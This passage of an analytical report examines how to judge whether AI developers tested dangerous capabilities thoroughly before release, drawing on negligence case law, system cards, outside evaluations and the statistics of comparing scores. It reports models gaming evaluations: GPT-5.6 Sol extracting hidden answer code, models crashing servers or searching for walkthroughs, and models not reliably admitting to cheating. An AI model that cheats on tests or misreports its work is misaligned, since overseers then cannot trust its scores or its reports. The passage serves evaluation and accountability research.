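Legal scholars have begun to apply the tugboat case to AI, though mostly to safety duties in general rather than to elicitation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses it to argue that common practice should not override reasonable practice, and that expert knowledge of the risks should determine what is reasonable for AI. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares the radio to a developer's safety logs and risk assessments, arguing that the developer has a duty to act on them because they are available. The comparison is a little loose, since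 a radio picks up a forecast that somebody else has made, while an evaluation produces useful evidence only if the developer designs it well. But it fits very closely when a developer ignored a warning in its own logs that scores were still rising when the token budget ran out.

### Putting a price on two more weeks

Hand turned this kind of reasoning into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), another Second Circuit case. A barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. The man in charge of it had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save the barge. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if B < PL.

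For extra testing, B is what the testing costs and PL has to be the expected loss that it would prevent, because a test rarely removes the whole risk. The preventable loss depends on three probabilities:

- *q*, the chance that the model has a dangerous capability which the first round of tests missed;
- *d*, the chance that two more weeks would reveal it;
- *h*, the chance that the missed capability would otherwise lead to a disaster which stronger safeguards would have prevented.

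Reasonable care then calls for the extra two weeks if B < *q* × *d* × *h* × L.

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose staff and computing cost $1 million and a two-week release delay costs another $2 million, so B is $3 million. Suppose also that *q* is 5%, *d* is 40%, *h* is 1% and L is $10 billion. The preventable loss is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.01 × $10 billion, or $2 million. That is less than $3 million, so the developer could reasonably stop. Changing one fact at a time gives different answers.

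| Invented situation | Cost of two more weeks | Preventable loss | Does the formula call for the testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the first results looks suspicious | $3 million | $2 million | No |
| Scores were still rising at the cap, so *q* is 20% | $3 million | $8 million | Yes |
| The tests can run alongside other release work, with no delay | $1 million | $2 million | Yes |
| The strongest available safeguards are already in place, so *h* is 0 | $3 million | $0 | No |

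The second row closely parallels Hand's opinion. He observed that an unattended barge is more dangerous when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, and he held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbour. He also wrote that the barge must not be that person's prison. Similarly, nobody can expect a developer to test forever, but warning signs in its own results can oblige it to continue.

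Critics can easily misuse this formula by setting *q* at 100% once outsiders have demonstrated the capability. *q* should be the estimate a competent tester would have given before release. Developers can misuse the formula too, by choosing values of L and *h* that favor them, because nobody knows either to within a factor of ten. If L were $1 billion instead of $10 billion, the formula would not justify more testing in any of the four rows. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that scholars dispute whether the formula defines negligence at all. For elicitation, it is most useful for showing which facts would change the answer. A critic should ask for the score curve and the release schedule before arguing about how much a catastrophe would cost.

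### The duty to test, and dangers nobody could know

Clarence Borel installed insulation containing asbestos from 1936 to 1969 and died of diseases caused by it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict against the manufacturers. The judges held them to the knowledge and skill of an expert, which requires a manufacturer to keep up with the science and to test its own product, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved". The manufacturers had known, or should have known, of decades of medical studies of asbestos, yet none of them had tested how their products affected the workers who used them.

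For an AI developer, this rules out the defence that no outsider had yet shown the capability. It also means that the developer should put more effort into testing for more dangerous capabilities. A casual test may be enough for a model's ability to write advertising copy, but not for its ability to help make a pathogen.

One study the judges discussed also shows how a test can mislead by stopping too soon. In 1945, researchers examined insulation workers in US Navy shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and doctors usually can't diagnose the disease until ten to twenty years after the first exposure. The researchers warned that steadier exposure would have produced more cases. A cybersecurity test with a small token cap has the same weakness if models start to succeed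 only with more tokens than the cap allows. An expert would be expected to know this and to report the low score with that caveat.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let asbestos manufacturers use the state-of-the-art defence, even though it assumed for the sake of argument that the dangers had been undiscoverable. The judges reasoned that strict liability concerns the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct, and that those who profit from a product should bear its costs. They added that the state of the art depends partly on how much the industry has spent on safety research, so a company that spent too little should not benefit from the resulting ignorance.

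Two years later, the same court retreated in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about a woman whose teeth had turned grey because she took the antibiotic Declomycin as a small child. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that drug manufacturers must warn of dangers they knew of, or should have known of from "reasonably obtainable or available knowledge". The judges wrote that they would disagree with *Beshada* if it meant that it never matters whether a danger was knowable. The court restated *Beshada*'s rule for asbestos in a 2020 case, but *Feldman* is closer to California's approach. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that evidence about the state of the art is relevant whenever a claim depends on what the manufacturer could have known.

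*Feldman* is the better guide to whether a developer tested carelessly, because *Beshada* is about who should pay when nobody was careless. *Beshada*'s point about research spending still applies to AI, since a few developers have much of the world's practical knowledge of how to elicit capabilities from their own models. If one of them has barely studied elicitation, its claim that a technique was unknown deserves little sympathy.

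The *Feldman* judges also said that a warning of an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". The general caveat that evaluations give only a lower bound is similarly uninformative, because it doesn't specify which capability might be higher, by how much, or with what method. A developer that saw scores still rising in a particular test would have to report that.

### Applying the cases to an elicitation technique

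The cases suggest four questions about whatever the outsiders added. The easiest to answer is whether anyone had published the technique before the developer finished testing. In *Beshada*, the judges called a danger knowable if a scientist could have found it with tests that existed at the time, even if nobody had run them. A developer may therefore have to combine familiar methods that no one had yet combined on its kind of model, but it does not have to invent new methods.

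A developer should be expected to know about a published technique only if it could realistically have found it. Papers from major conferences, popular public repositories and reports from government institutes are easy to find, as is anything in the developer's own files, including complaints from its users. In *Feldman*, the judges wrote that complaints from a substantial number of doctors or consumers could oblige a manufacturer to warn, and eight doctors had complained about Declomycin in 1963 alone. If early testers tell a developer that a simple change of prompt makes its model much better at finding software flaws, the developer knows about that technique even if nobody has published it.

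Cost matters too, and the radio set is a good benchmark for it. If the outsiders spent $500 on computing and used a free scaffold, the developer can't use expense as an excuse. If they spent $2 million, a reviewer should compare that cost with the harm at stake, not with the developer's total revenue, because a large company could afford almost any single test but can't run all of them.

The last question is whether the technique was known to work on similar models. The experts in *Feldman* disagreed about how much evidence from similar products should count. By 1960, researchers had linked other drugs in the same family to stained teeth, but mostly in animals or in patients who took massive doses. The plaintiff's expert thought the manufacturer should have started investigating in 1956. The defence's expert thought only controlled studies of Declomycin itself could have established the danger.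 The plaintiff's expert has the stronger position for AI, because trying a method on a new model usually takes days, while a drug trial takes years. If a technique worked well on the developer's previous model, that is a good reason to try it on the next one, even if it may not work there.

If all four answers go against a developer that promised "appropriate" elicitation, it should have used the technique or explained why it didn't. This clearly applies to the basic techniques that Anthropic left out in its first year, which were public, easy to find, cheap and known to help. The case for larger token budgets in cybersecurity tests is less clear. After AISI and Irregular published their results, a developer could no longer claim that the technique was unknown, but it could still object to the cost of anything beyond a few long trial runs.

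If the technique was public and needed few resources but nobody had tried it on similar models, the developer should at least have tried it out on a small scale. If nobody had published it and the developer didn't know of it privately, the outside result is very weak evidence of how carefully the developer tested.

### Where the analogy fails

The duties in these cases exist whether or not a company has promised anything, while a framework is a promise and can demand more than reasonable care. Amazon said that it would determine the "outer bounds" of its models' critical capabilities, which requires more than testing as well as a prudent company would. A promise can also demand less than reasonable care, or nothing at all, as with xAI's policy, and a company that keeps it may still be negligent. The legal cases should therefore be used to interpret a framework's vague words, not to replace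 its clear ones. For example, OpenAI promises "the best presently-available scaffolds", and a cost-benefit calculation can't justify reading that as "adequate scaffolds".

Custom is also weaker evidence for AI than it was for tugs. Many owners ran tugs along the American coast, and a court could learn something from what most of them did. Only about a dozen AI companies have published frameworks, and they may all be under the same pressure to release quickly. If three of them stop testing at the same token budget, that may reflect this pressure more than agreement about what is safe. Much of what they do is also private, so an outsider may not know what the custom is.

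In most disputes about elicitation, nobody has been hurt. Borel's lawyers could point to his lungs and to half a century of medical literature, but someone who captures a flag that the developer's tests missed has shown only that the model has a capability. The new European directive compensates only people who have suffered actual damage. A dangerous capability is also not always a defect, because the skill that lets a model break into a server also lets it find the vulnerability so that the owner can fix it. If there is a defect, it is more likely to be that the safeguards are too weak for what the model can do.

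In American product cases, "state of the art" is a defense that lets a manufacturer argue that nobody could have known or done better at the time. The European Code of Practice uses the phrase to set a duty stricter than best practice. A developer that signed the Code can't meet that duty with a defense that would have satisfied the *Feldman* court.

*Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a standard of care for developers of AI agents, argues that most judges and juries lack the expertise to assess whether an AI system's outputs were reasonable. It proposes that they instead check whether the developer built in specific features that keep people involved. A similar list for elicitation might include testing a low-refusal version of the model, making repeated attempts and running at least one test well past the usual budget. People without technical training could check such a list, but it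 would go out of date quickly, which is why Anthropic dropped its own fixed figures in 2024.

Courts can also demand documents, unlike a critic who has only a system card. Under the new European directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A developer that refuses to give its token budget or describe its scaffold, even after someone has beaten its score, should not get the benefit of the doubt on those points, though it would be unfair to presume careless testing every time a system card leaves out a detail.

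## Establishing what the developer did before release

A critic who can't demand documents has to reconstruct the developer's testing from what it chose to publish, mainly the system card. A risk report may explain how the results affected the release decision, and outside testers sometimes publish accounts of the access they had. The critic needs enough detail about the developer's set-up to say what the outside demonstration added to it.

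*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks developed in consultation with 23 experts, is the most useful guide to what a system card should contain. Scores under the standard depend only on the reporting, so a developer that described weak testing in full could still score well. Most of the checklist below comes from the standard and applies equally to cybersecurity.

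| Item | What a reader needs to know | Why it matters when outsiders score higher |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the developer tested the released model or an earlier snapshot | The outsiders may have had a stronger model |
| Refusals | Which safeguards were on, how many tasks the model refused, and whether testers tried to get round them | The gap may come from refusals and not from ability |
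| Scaffold and tools | What software ran the model, and what it could search or execute | These are the commonest additions |
| Tokens, time and attempts | The caps, the number of tries, and whether the score is an average or the best result | Without them nobody can say who spent more |
| Fine-tuning | What data the developer used, and for what purpose | Training against refusals differs from training on the task |
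| Staff time and prompt revisions | Hours spent on this particular test, and how many prompts the team tried | A first attempt is weaker evidence than a score that resisted weeks of work |
| Transcripts | How many failed runs somebody read, and why they failed | Broken tools and bugs show up here |
| Outside testers | Who they were, which version they had, for how long, and who could edit their findings | They may confirm much less than their names suggest |

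The standard requires developers to explain how they designed their prompts, but not to say how many they tried. Only the sample wording mentions staff hours for the capability tests or reading transcripts for failures unrelated to ability. The sample shows how specific a good answer can be. Its fictional developer reports that staff spent 240 hours on ways to get around the safeguards, then another 12 on one test where the model kept refusing. A reader can compare those figures with an outsider's weekend of work, but couldn't if the developer had reported only that it used "custom fine-tuning".

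A careful developer tests its model both with and without safeguards, because the safeguard-free version doesn't always score higher. The training that removes refusals can also damage the model, and McCaslin and colleagues point to two tests in which the ordinary version of OpenAI's o1 did better. Readers should also look for results under more than one set-up. In another of the standard's invented examples, a model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% with that scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five answers. A developer that had published all three figures could hardly be accused of hiding anything if an outsider later reached 60%.

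### Failures that modest work would fix

Transcripts deserve the most attention because they show why the model failed. METR's March 2024 guidelines on elicitation center on this question and sort failures into three groups. Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and a small amount of training, a better scaffold or a bug fix would remove them. They include ethical refusals, badly formatted answers, tools that don't work, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its token budget left. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Tradeoffs fall between the two. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on long tasks, but telling it to hurry would make it do worse on other tasks.

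Evaluators following the guidelines first run the model on a set of practice tasks, sort its failures, fix what they can and repeat. They may stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and either all the major types of failure or the five most important. Then they run the tasks they held back. If a spurious failure turns up there, they can fix it and run the task again, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success, but real failures still count as failures.

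Spurious failures usually don't take an expert to spot. According to METR, those that come from the model's habits tend to recur in the same direction, and an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task should be able to recognise and correct them. If a large share of a developer's reported failures are spurious, that is direct evidence of weak elicitation, because the developer didn't make easy fixes.

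OpenAI's published figures show how much refusals can lower a test score. Its model GPT-5.4 scored 65% on the 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, or 83.8% with refusals and evasive answers counted as successes. Those responses made up 18.8 of the 35 points it lost, or more than half. Counting them all as successes is generous. If the model would have answered those questions correctly as often as it did the others, its score would have been 65 ÷ 81.2, or about 80%, which is also OpenAI's warning line on this test. The raw score alone makes the model look comfortably below that line. A developer that can't remove the refusals should publish the score both ways, as OpenAI did.

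A low share of spurious failures is weaker evidence of strong elicitation than a high share is of weak elicitation. METR accepts that a real failure may come from a scaffold that isn't sophisticated enough. Developers also decide for themselves which failures are real, and have some incentive to call a failure real. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses, and had not yet used them in a full evaluation when it published them.

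The guidelines also list warning signs that a reader can sometimes check without transcripts, such as a low success rate on relatively easy tasks. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, on finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, the model solved 5 of 44 "easy" challenges and 10 of 77 "medium" ones. A reader following METR's advice would ask whether the set-up had limited the model's performance. It is at least as likely that the challenges were too hard for the model, since even the easy ones involved flaws that nobody had reported.

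METR wants evaluators to finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to do so. Ideally, another team then tries. An outside demonstration is an unplanned version of that check, and one that dramatically improved performance with a simple change of prompt would be very damaging to a developer that had signed the declaration.

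A developer can report that it reviewed its evaluation transcripts, even if few readers will ever see the full set. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a good example from that model's system card. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability evaluations, covering two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only version. It then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade each one for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. Anthropic called this check lightweight. It would catch refusals, but a grader looking for unwillingness could easily miss failures caused by a broken tool.

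### What eight developers disclosed in 2025

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared what eight developers had published about elicitation for one leading model each. It used the elicitation requirement in the European Code of Practice as its yardstick. Three developers had reported methods:

- Anthropic, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, described flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests, up to five attempts in a virology test, prompts revised after studying failures, and helpful-only versions in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
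- OpenAI, for GPT-5, reported up to 12 attempts at hacking challenges and several runs per task in tests of AI research. It also mentioned helpful-only versions, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant", but didn't specify which evaluations had used which.
- Google DeepMind, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the most precise budgets. It allowed 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests, and in machine-learning research it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours.

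Google's last two figures each come to about 32 hours in total, so comparing them shows what longer runs add for the same total time. An outsider who let the model work on one task for two days would know how far they had gone beyond Google's testing. OpenAI's "where relevant" is much less useful, because someone disputing a particular biology score can't tell whether OpenAI used a helpful-only version for that test.

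The institute entered "Not Mentioned" for the other five developers: Meta (Llama 4), xAI (Grok-4), DeepSeek (R1), Z.ai (GLM-4.6) and Alibaba (Qwen3-Max). They had disclosed no test-time computing, scaffold, tools, prompting or low-refusal version. The entry covers only what they published, and any of the five may have done work that it did not disclose. A critic who beats one of their scores has nothing to compare the result with.

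### GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 against the checklist

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as a family of three models, with Sol the most capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is fairly informative about tools and budgets. For a set of 63 hacking challenges, OpenAI gave the models a Linux machine with common attack tools installed. On ExploitGym, it measured success against output tokens under two-hour and six-hour limits. On a test of attacking web applications, it averaged three runs, and it reports running only 34 of the 40 challenges because of infrastructure problems. OpenAI also plots results across levels of reasoning effort instead of giving single scores, so a reader can see whether more reasoning was still helping.

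The card has much less on human effort. OpenAI writes that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", the same vague phrase it used a year earlier, and doesn't say how many staff hours or prompt revisions its capability tests involved. The one large figure for effort, more than 700,000 GPU hours, is for an automated search for jailbreaks, which tests the safeguards and not the underlying capability. OpenAI doesn't identify the version it used for its own biology tests. At least one of them involved a version that sometimes refused, although SecureBio received a version without safeguards.

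The most important gap is in a test that helped decide the classification. To rule out the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI had Sol look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, in campaigns lasting several days. OpenAI describes the computing budget only as high, and does not say how many projects it covered, how many runs it made or how often people redirected the work. Someone who later got a working browser attack out of Sol couldn't tell whether they had used ten times as much computing power as OpenAI or a tenth as much. OpenAI does explain that Sol fell short because it chose badly among its leads and struggled to turn crashes into controlled attacks. These sound like real failures in METR's sense. If the diagnosis is right, it is some evidence that sloppy elicitation was not the cause.

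In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones. The executive summary bases this largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos and did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos below the higher threshold. To check this decision, a reader has to examine how both models were elicited and whether anybody tried to remove those weaknesses with better tools or further training, since a weakness that a decent scaffold would fix is a poor reason for the lower classification.

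Anthropic did use a helpful-only version in at least one test, of planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) lists METR and a firm called Frontier Design among the model's outside evaluators. METR's evaluation can't settle a dispute about weapons, because its five tasks were used to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR had ten business days of access, half of what the European Code gives as an example for evaluation teams. It also says it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. On misalignment, the system card refers to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which is public only in redacted form.

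### Why developers withhold details

Developers have two serious reasons to leave information out of what they publish. The first is that people could misuse it. A prompt that overcomes a model's refusals in a test may also work for a criminal, and a sample question about modifying a pathogen may teach a reader something dangerous. OpenAI wrote a fuller internal report on GPT-5.6's safeguards but published only a summary, because some of the details could help attackers. The second reason is to protect trade secrets. A rival could learn from a good scaffold or a description of training data, and even the probabilities a model assigns to its next words can reveal details of its architecture.

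Critics reply that these reasons cover only part of the checklist. An attacker learns almost nothing from a token cap, a count of attempts or the number of hours staff spent on a test. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show truly hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the system card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) adds that several developers already share many details with selected outside organisations, and argues that a wider pool of reviewers could suggest improvements to the methods.

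The critics are right that developers should disclose the numbers. Their case is weaker for scaffolds, because a description detailed enough for readers to judge a scaffold may also let others copy it. A statement from an independent body is a reasonable substitute for that description. If a developer provides neither the details nor such a statement, readers have to take its word.

### What silence permits one to infer

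When a card doesn't mention a step, that is evidence that the developer skipped it only if the developer would probably have reported taking it. Let *p* be the chance, before reading the card, that the developer took a step such as testing a low-refusal version. Let *r* be the chance that it would mention the step if it had taken it. If the developer never claims work it did not do, the chance that it took the step but did not mention it, given that the card omits it, is *p*(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *pr*).

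Suppose *p* is 70%. If a developer nearly always reports such things (*r* = 90%), silence lowers the chance to about 19%. If it rarely reports anything (*r* = 10%), silence lowers the chance only to about 68%. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions in Sonnet 4.5's weapons tests, so if a later card didn't mention them, a reader should suspect that Anthropic had stopped using them. The silence of the five developers in the 2025 comparison is much weaker evidence of what they did.

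A critic also can't treat an unreported number as zero or one. If a card gives no count of attempts, for example, the critic can't present a hundred tries as a hundredfold increase. Nor can the developer claim credit for attempts it hasn't disclosed. The critic should write "unknown", ask the developer, and check whether any plausible answer would change the conclusion. If the developer still doesn't answer, its silence is more telling, because a direct question about a token cap is hard to overlook and easy to answer.

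Even when a developer publishes a lot, outside reviewers can be unable to establish what it did. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They praised the argument as unusually explicit, but could not establish whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not establish whether Google had used the argument in deciding to deploy the model.

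### What outside evaluators can confirm

Outsiders invited in before release can fill some of these gaps, depending on what the developer gives them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators get | What they can add on elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | They can query the model and read its output, with minimal information about it | They can show that a capability exists, and rule out refusals as the cause of a failure if they have a helpful-only version |
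| AL2 | They also get limited access to internals, such as word probabilities, and substantial information | They can measure more precisely and look for weak spots in the developer's own tests |
| AL3 | They have full access to internals, can fine-tune the model, and get comprehensive information | They can check whether a failure disappears after modest training |

Evaluators with no access before release are worse off than any of these, because the public version's guardrails can hide what the model can do and usage limits may keep them from running enough trials. Evaluators also need enough time, and Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They acknowledge that deeper access creates security risks and takes up the developer's staff time, but think that most of these problems can probably be handled with secure interfaces, confidentiality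 agreements and temporary accounts, which are familiar from audits in other industries.

When evaluators judge whether a developer tested carelessly, information about the tests can matter more than access to the model. If they can freely query and fine-tune the model, they can show that it does more than the developer reported, but they can't show what the developer tried unless they also see the developer's prompts, logs and internal results.

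Good access doesn't guarantee a usable measurement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold. It tried to estimate how long a human would need for software tasks that Sol completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR still concluded that Sol would not fully automate AI research, but it relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so that conclusion was not an independent check on OpenAI's elicitation.

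A reader should also find out who controlled the published text. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and tokens. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks which evaluations were partnerships and which had no company involvement. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

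## Comparing the two results on equal terms

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and an outside team later reports 65%. The outside team may have changed the number of attempts, the token budget, the scaffold, the tools, the safeguards and the model's training, all at once. Perhaps the developer should have tried some of these changes but had no reason to try the others, so judging it fairly requires knowing how much each change contributed to the gap. Part of the gap may also be unrelated to elicitation.

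### Changing one factor at a time

The outsiders, or a third party, should first run the developer's reported set-up with the same version of the model, the same tasks and the same scoring. If they don't get roughly 20%, something unreported differs, and they need to find it before going further. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs public benchmarks, for example, measured 55% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The reported score was 65%. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but couldn't identify them, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are). Epoch found that most developers' reported scores were close to its own, so such mismatches seem uncommon on that test.

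The next step is to add one ingredient, rerun the whole test and record the score. Three ingredients give eight possible set-ups. The numbers here are invented.

| Set-up | Tasks solved out of 40 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's reported set-up | 8 | 20% |
| With a better scaffold | 12 | 30% |
| With a larger token budget | 10 | 25% |
| With further training on attack-writing | 10 | 25% |
| Scaffold and tokens | 20 | 50% |
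| Scaffold and training | 16 | 40% |
| Tokens and training | 14 | 35% |
| All three | 26 | 65% |

Adding the scaffold first raises the score by 10 points, from 20% to 30%, while adding it last raises it by 30 points, from 35% to 65%. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the ingredients help each other. A model that can't keep notes, for instance, may waste most of a large token budget repeating the same steps. Here the extra tokens add 5 points alone and 20 points once the better scaffold is in place. A critic who wants to blame the developer for ignoring a free public scaffold will be tempted to add it last, and the developer's defenders will be tempted to add it first.

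The solution is to average the points each ingredient adds over every possible order. Three ingredients can be added in six orders, in which the scaffold adds 10, 10, 25, 30, 15 and 30 points, an average of 20. The same calculation gives 15 points for the tokens and 10 for the training, and the three averages add up to the full gap of 45. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

Testing every combination of six ingredients would require 64 set-ups, more than most outsiders can run. A method that needs fewer set-ups is to start from the full outside set-up and remove one ingredient at a time, much as Riegler and colleagues did when they removed the hand-made parts from their pipeline. This shows which ingredients the result depended on, but the losses won't add up to the gap. In the example, the losses are 30, 25 and 15 points, or 70 in total.

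A single row of the table is often more useful than the averages for judging the developer. If a competent tester would have used the scaffold and the larger budget but not the extra training, the developer should have reported about 50%, and finding that figure doesn't require working out how much each change contributed. The averages are useful for describing the gap, for instance when someone claims it was "mostly the scaffold".

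All of this assumes that only one thing changes at each step, which is hard to arrange. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks and took more care than most. He published his plan in advance, gave five models the same questions and allowed three attempts at each. Even so, one scaffold used a different web tool from the other two, so comparisons with it mix the effects of the scaffold and the tool. A software defect also broke some runs. The best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks were 14 points apart when Starace counted those runs as failures and 28 points apart when he excluded them.

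### Sampling error on a 40-task test

A model that solves 20% of one set of 40 tasks would probably solve a different percentage of another set of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger collection of possible tasks. If the model solves a proportion *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

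For the developer's 20% on 40 tasks, the standard error is 6.3 points and the interval runs from about 8% to 32%. For the outsiders' 65%, the standard error is 7.5 points and the interval runs from about 50% to 80%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 9.8 points. The 45-point gap is more than four times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

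The gains from individual steps are less certain. When the scaffold raises the score from 20% to 30%, the standard error of the difference is 9.6 points, so a gain of 10 could easily be luck. If the developer scored 20% on a 40-task test, an outside score has to reach about 40% before this method can distinguish the difference from noise. Many published gaps are smaller than that. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent entries in the ranking were not statistically significant.

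Outsiders can judge a gap more precisely if they know which tasks the developer's set-up solved, because they can then compare the results task by task. In the last step of the example, further training raises the score from 50% to 65%. Treated as two separate samples, the results are too close to show whether the gain is real. If the trained model solved the same 20 tasks as before and six new ones, the standard error of the difference falls to 5.7 points and the gain is probably real. If it solved 12 new tasks but failed six that it had solved before, the standard error is 10.5 points and the gain may be noise. A developer that publishes only an average therefore makes it harder for anyone to check whether a modest gap is real.

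Running 40 tasks five times gives a less precise score than running 200 different tasks once, because the 40 tasks are still a small sample. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly, four runs halve the variance of the score, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Precision falls further when tasks are related. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one. Forty hacking tasks drawn from ten programs could have the same problem. If the model always solved either all the tasks for a program or none, the test would effectively contain ten observations, and the standard error at a score of 20% would double to 12.6 points.

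The formula also fails for a score of zero, which is common in tests of the most dangerous skills. It gives a standard error of zero, as if the developer had proved that the model could never succeed. A better rule of thumb is that after *n* failures in a row, a true success rate of up to about 3 ÷ *n* is still plausible, which is 7.5% for 40 tasks. If a developer reports no successes in 40 tasks and an outsider reports two in 40, their results are compatible with the same success rate, though the outsider has shown that the model can sometimes succeed.

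### Other false gaps

**Different tasks.** Two teams can report scores on the same benchmark after running different sets of tasks. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 of the benchmark's 500 software repair tasks for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Epoch uses 484. Leaving out 16 of the 500 tasks can shift a score by at most 3.2 points, which happens if the model solves all the remaining tasks and none of the missing ones. The missing tasks therefore can't explain an outside score that is 20 points higher.

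Scoring can differ too. In METR's *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 real programming tasks. METR then read 15 of the submissions and found that none could be merged into the project without further work. If the developer had scored its model by this kind of review and the outsiders had used only automatic tests, their results would have differed widely even with the same elicitation.

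A model may have seen the answers to some test tasks during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company probed could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with the help of remembered details. If the developer and the outsiders test the same model on the same tasks, remembered answers inflate both scores, and the effect mostly cancels out. But they create a false gap if the developer used private tasks and the outsiders used public ones with published solutions, or if the outsiders tested a later version of the model that had seen more of the answers.

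The same audit found that some tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions. Of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not consistently solve, 59.4% had serious flaws, and many of the flawed tests had this fault. An outsider who repaired those tests would get a higher score without eliciting any new capability from the model.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes two kinds of cheating that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in its own records. Some models looked up the solution, for instance by searching the internet for a walkthrough of a hacking challenge. Others exploited the scoring, such as by crashing a server with a flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. On one internal cybersecurity benchmark, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded only because of cheating.

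That share is small, but it may not be equally small in both tests. If an outsider gives the model internet access, the model gains both a useful tool and a way to find the answers, and only the transcripts can show which of them raised the score. Asking the model whether it cheated can't replace reading the transcripts. AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it afterwards.

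A researcher who tells the model during a run to "look at the image parser" has done part of the search for it. A reviewer should count such help as one of the factors behind the result and ask for a run without it. If that isn't possible, the log should at least show what the researcher said and when, so that others can judge whether the hint contained the hard part of the solution.

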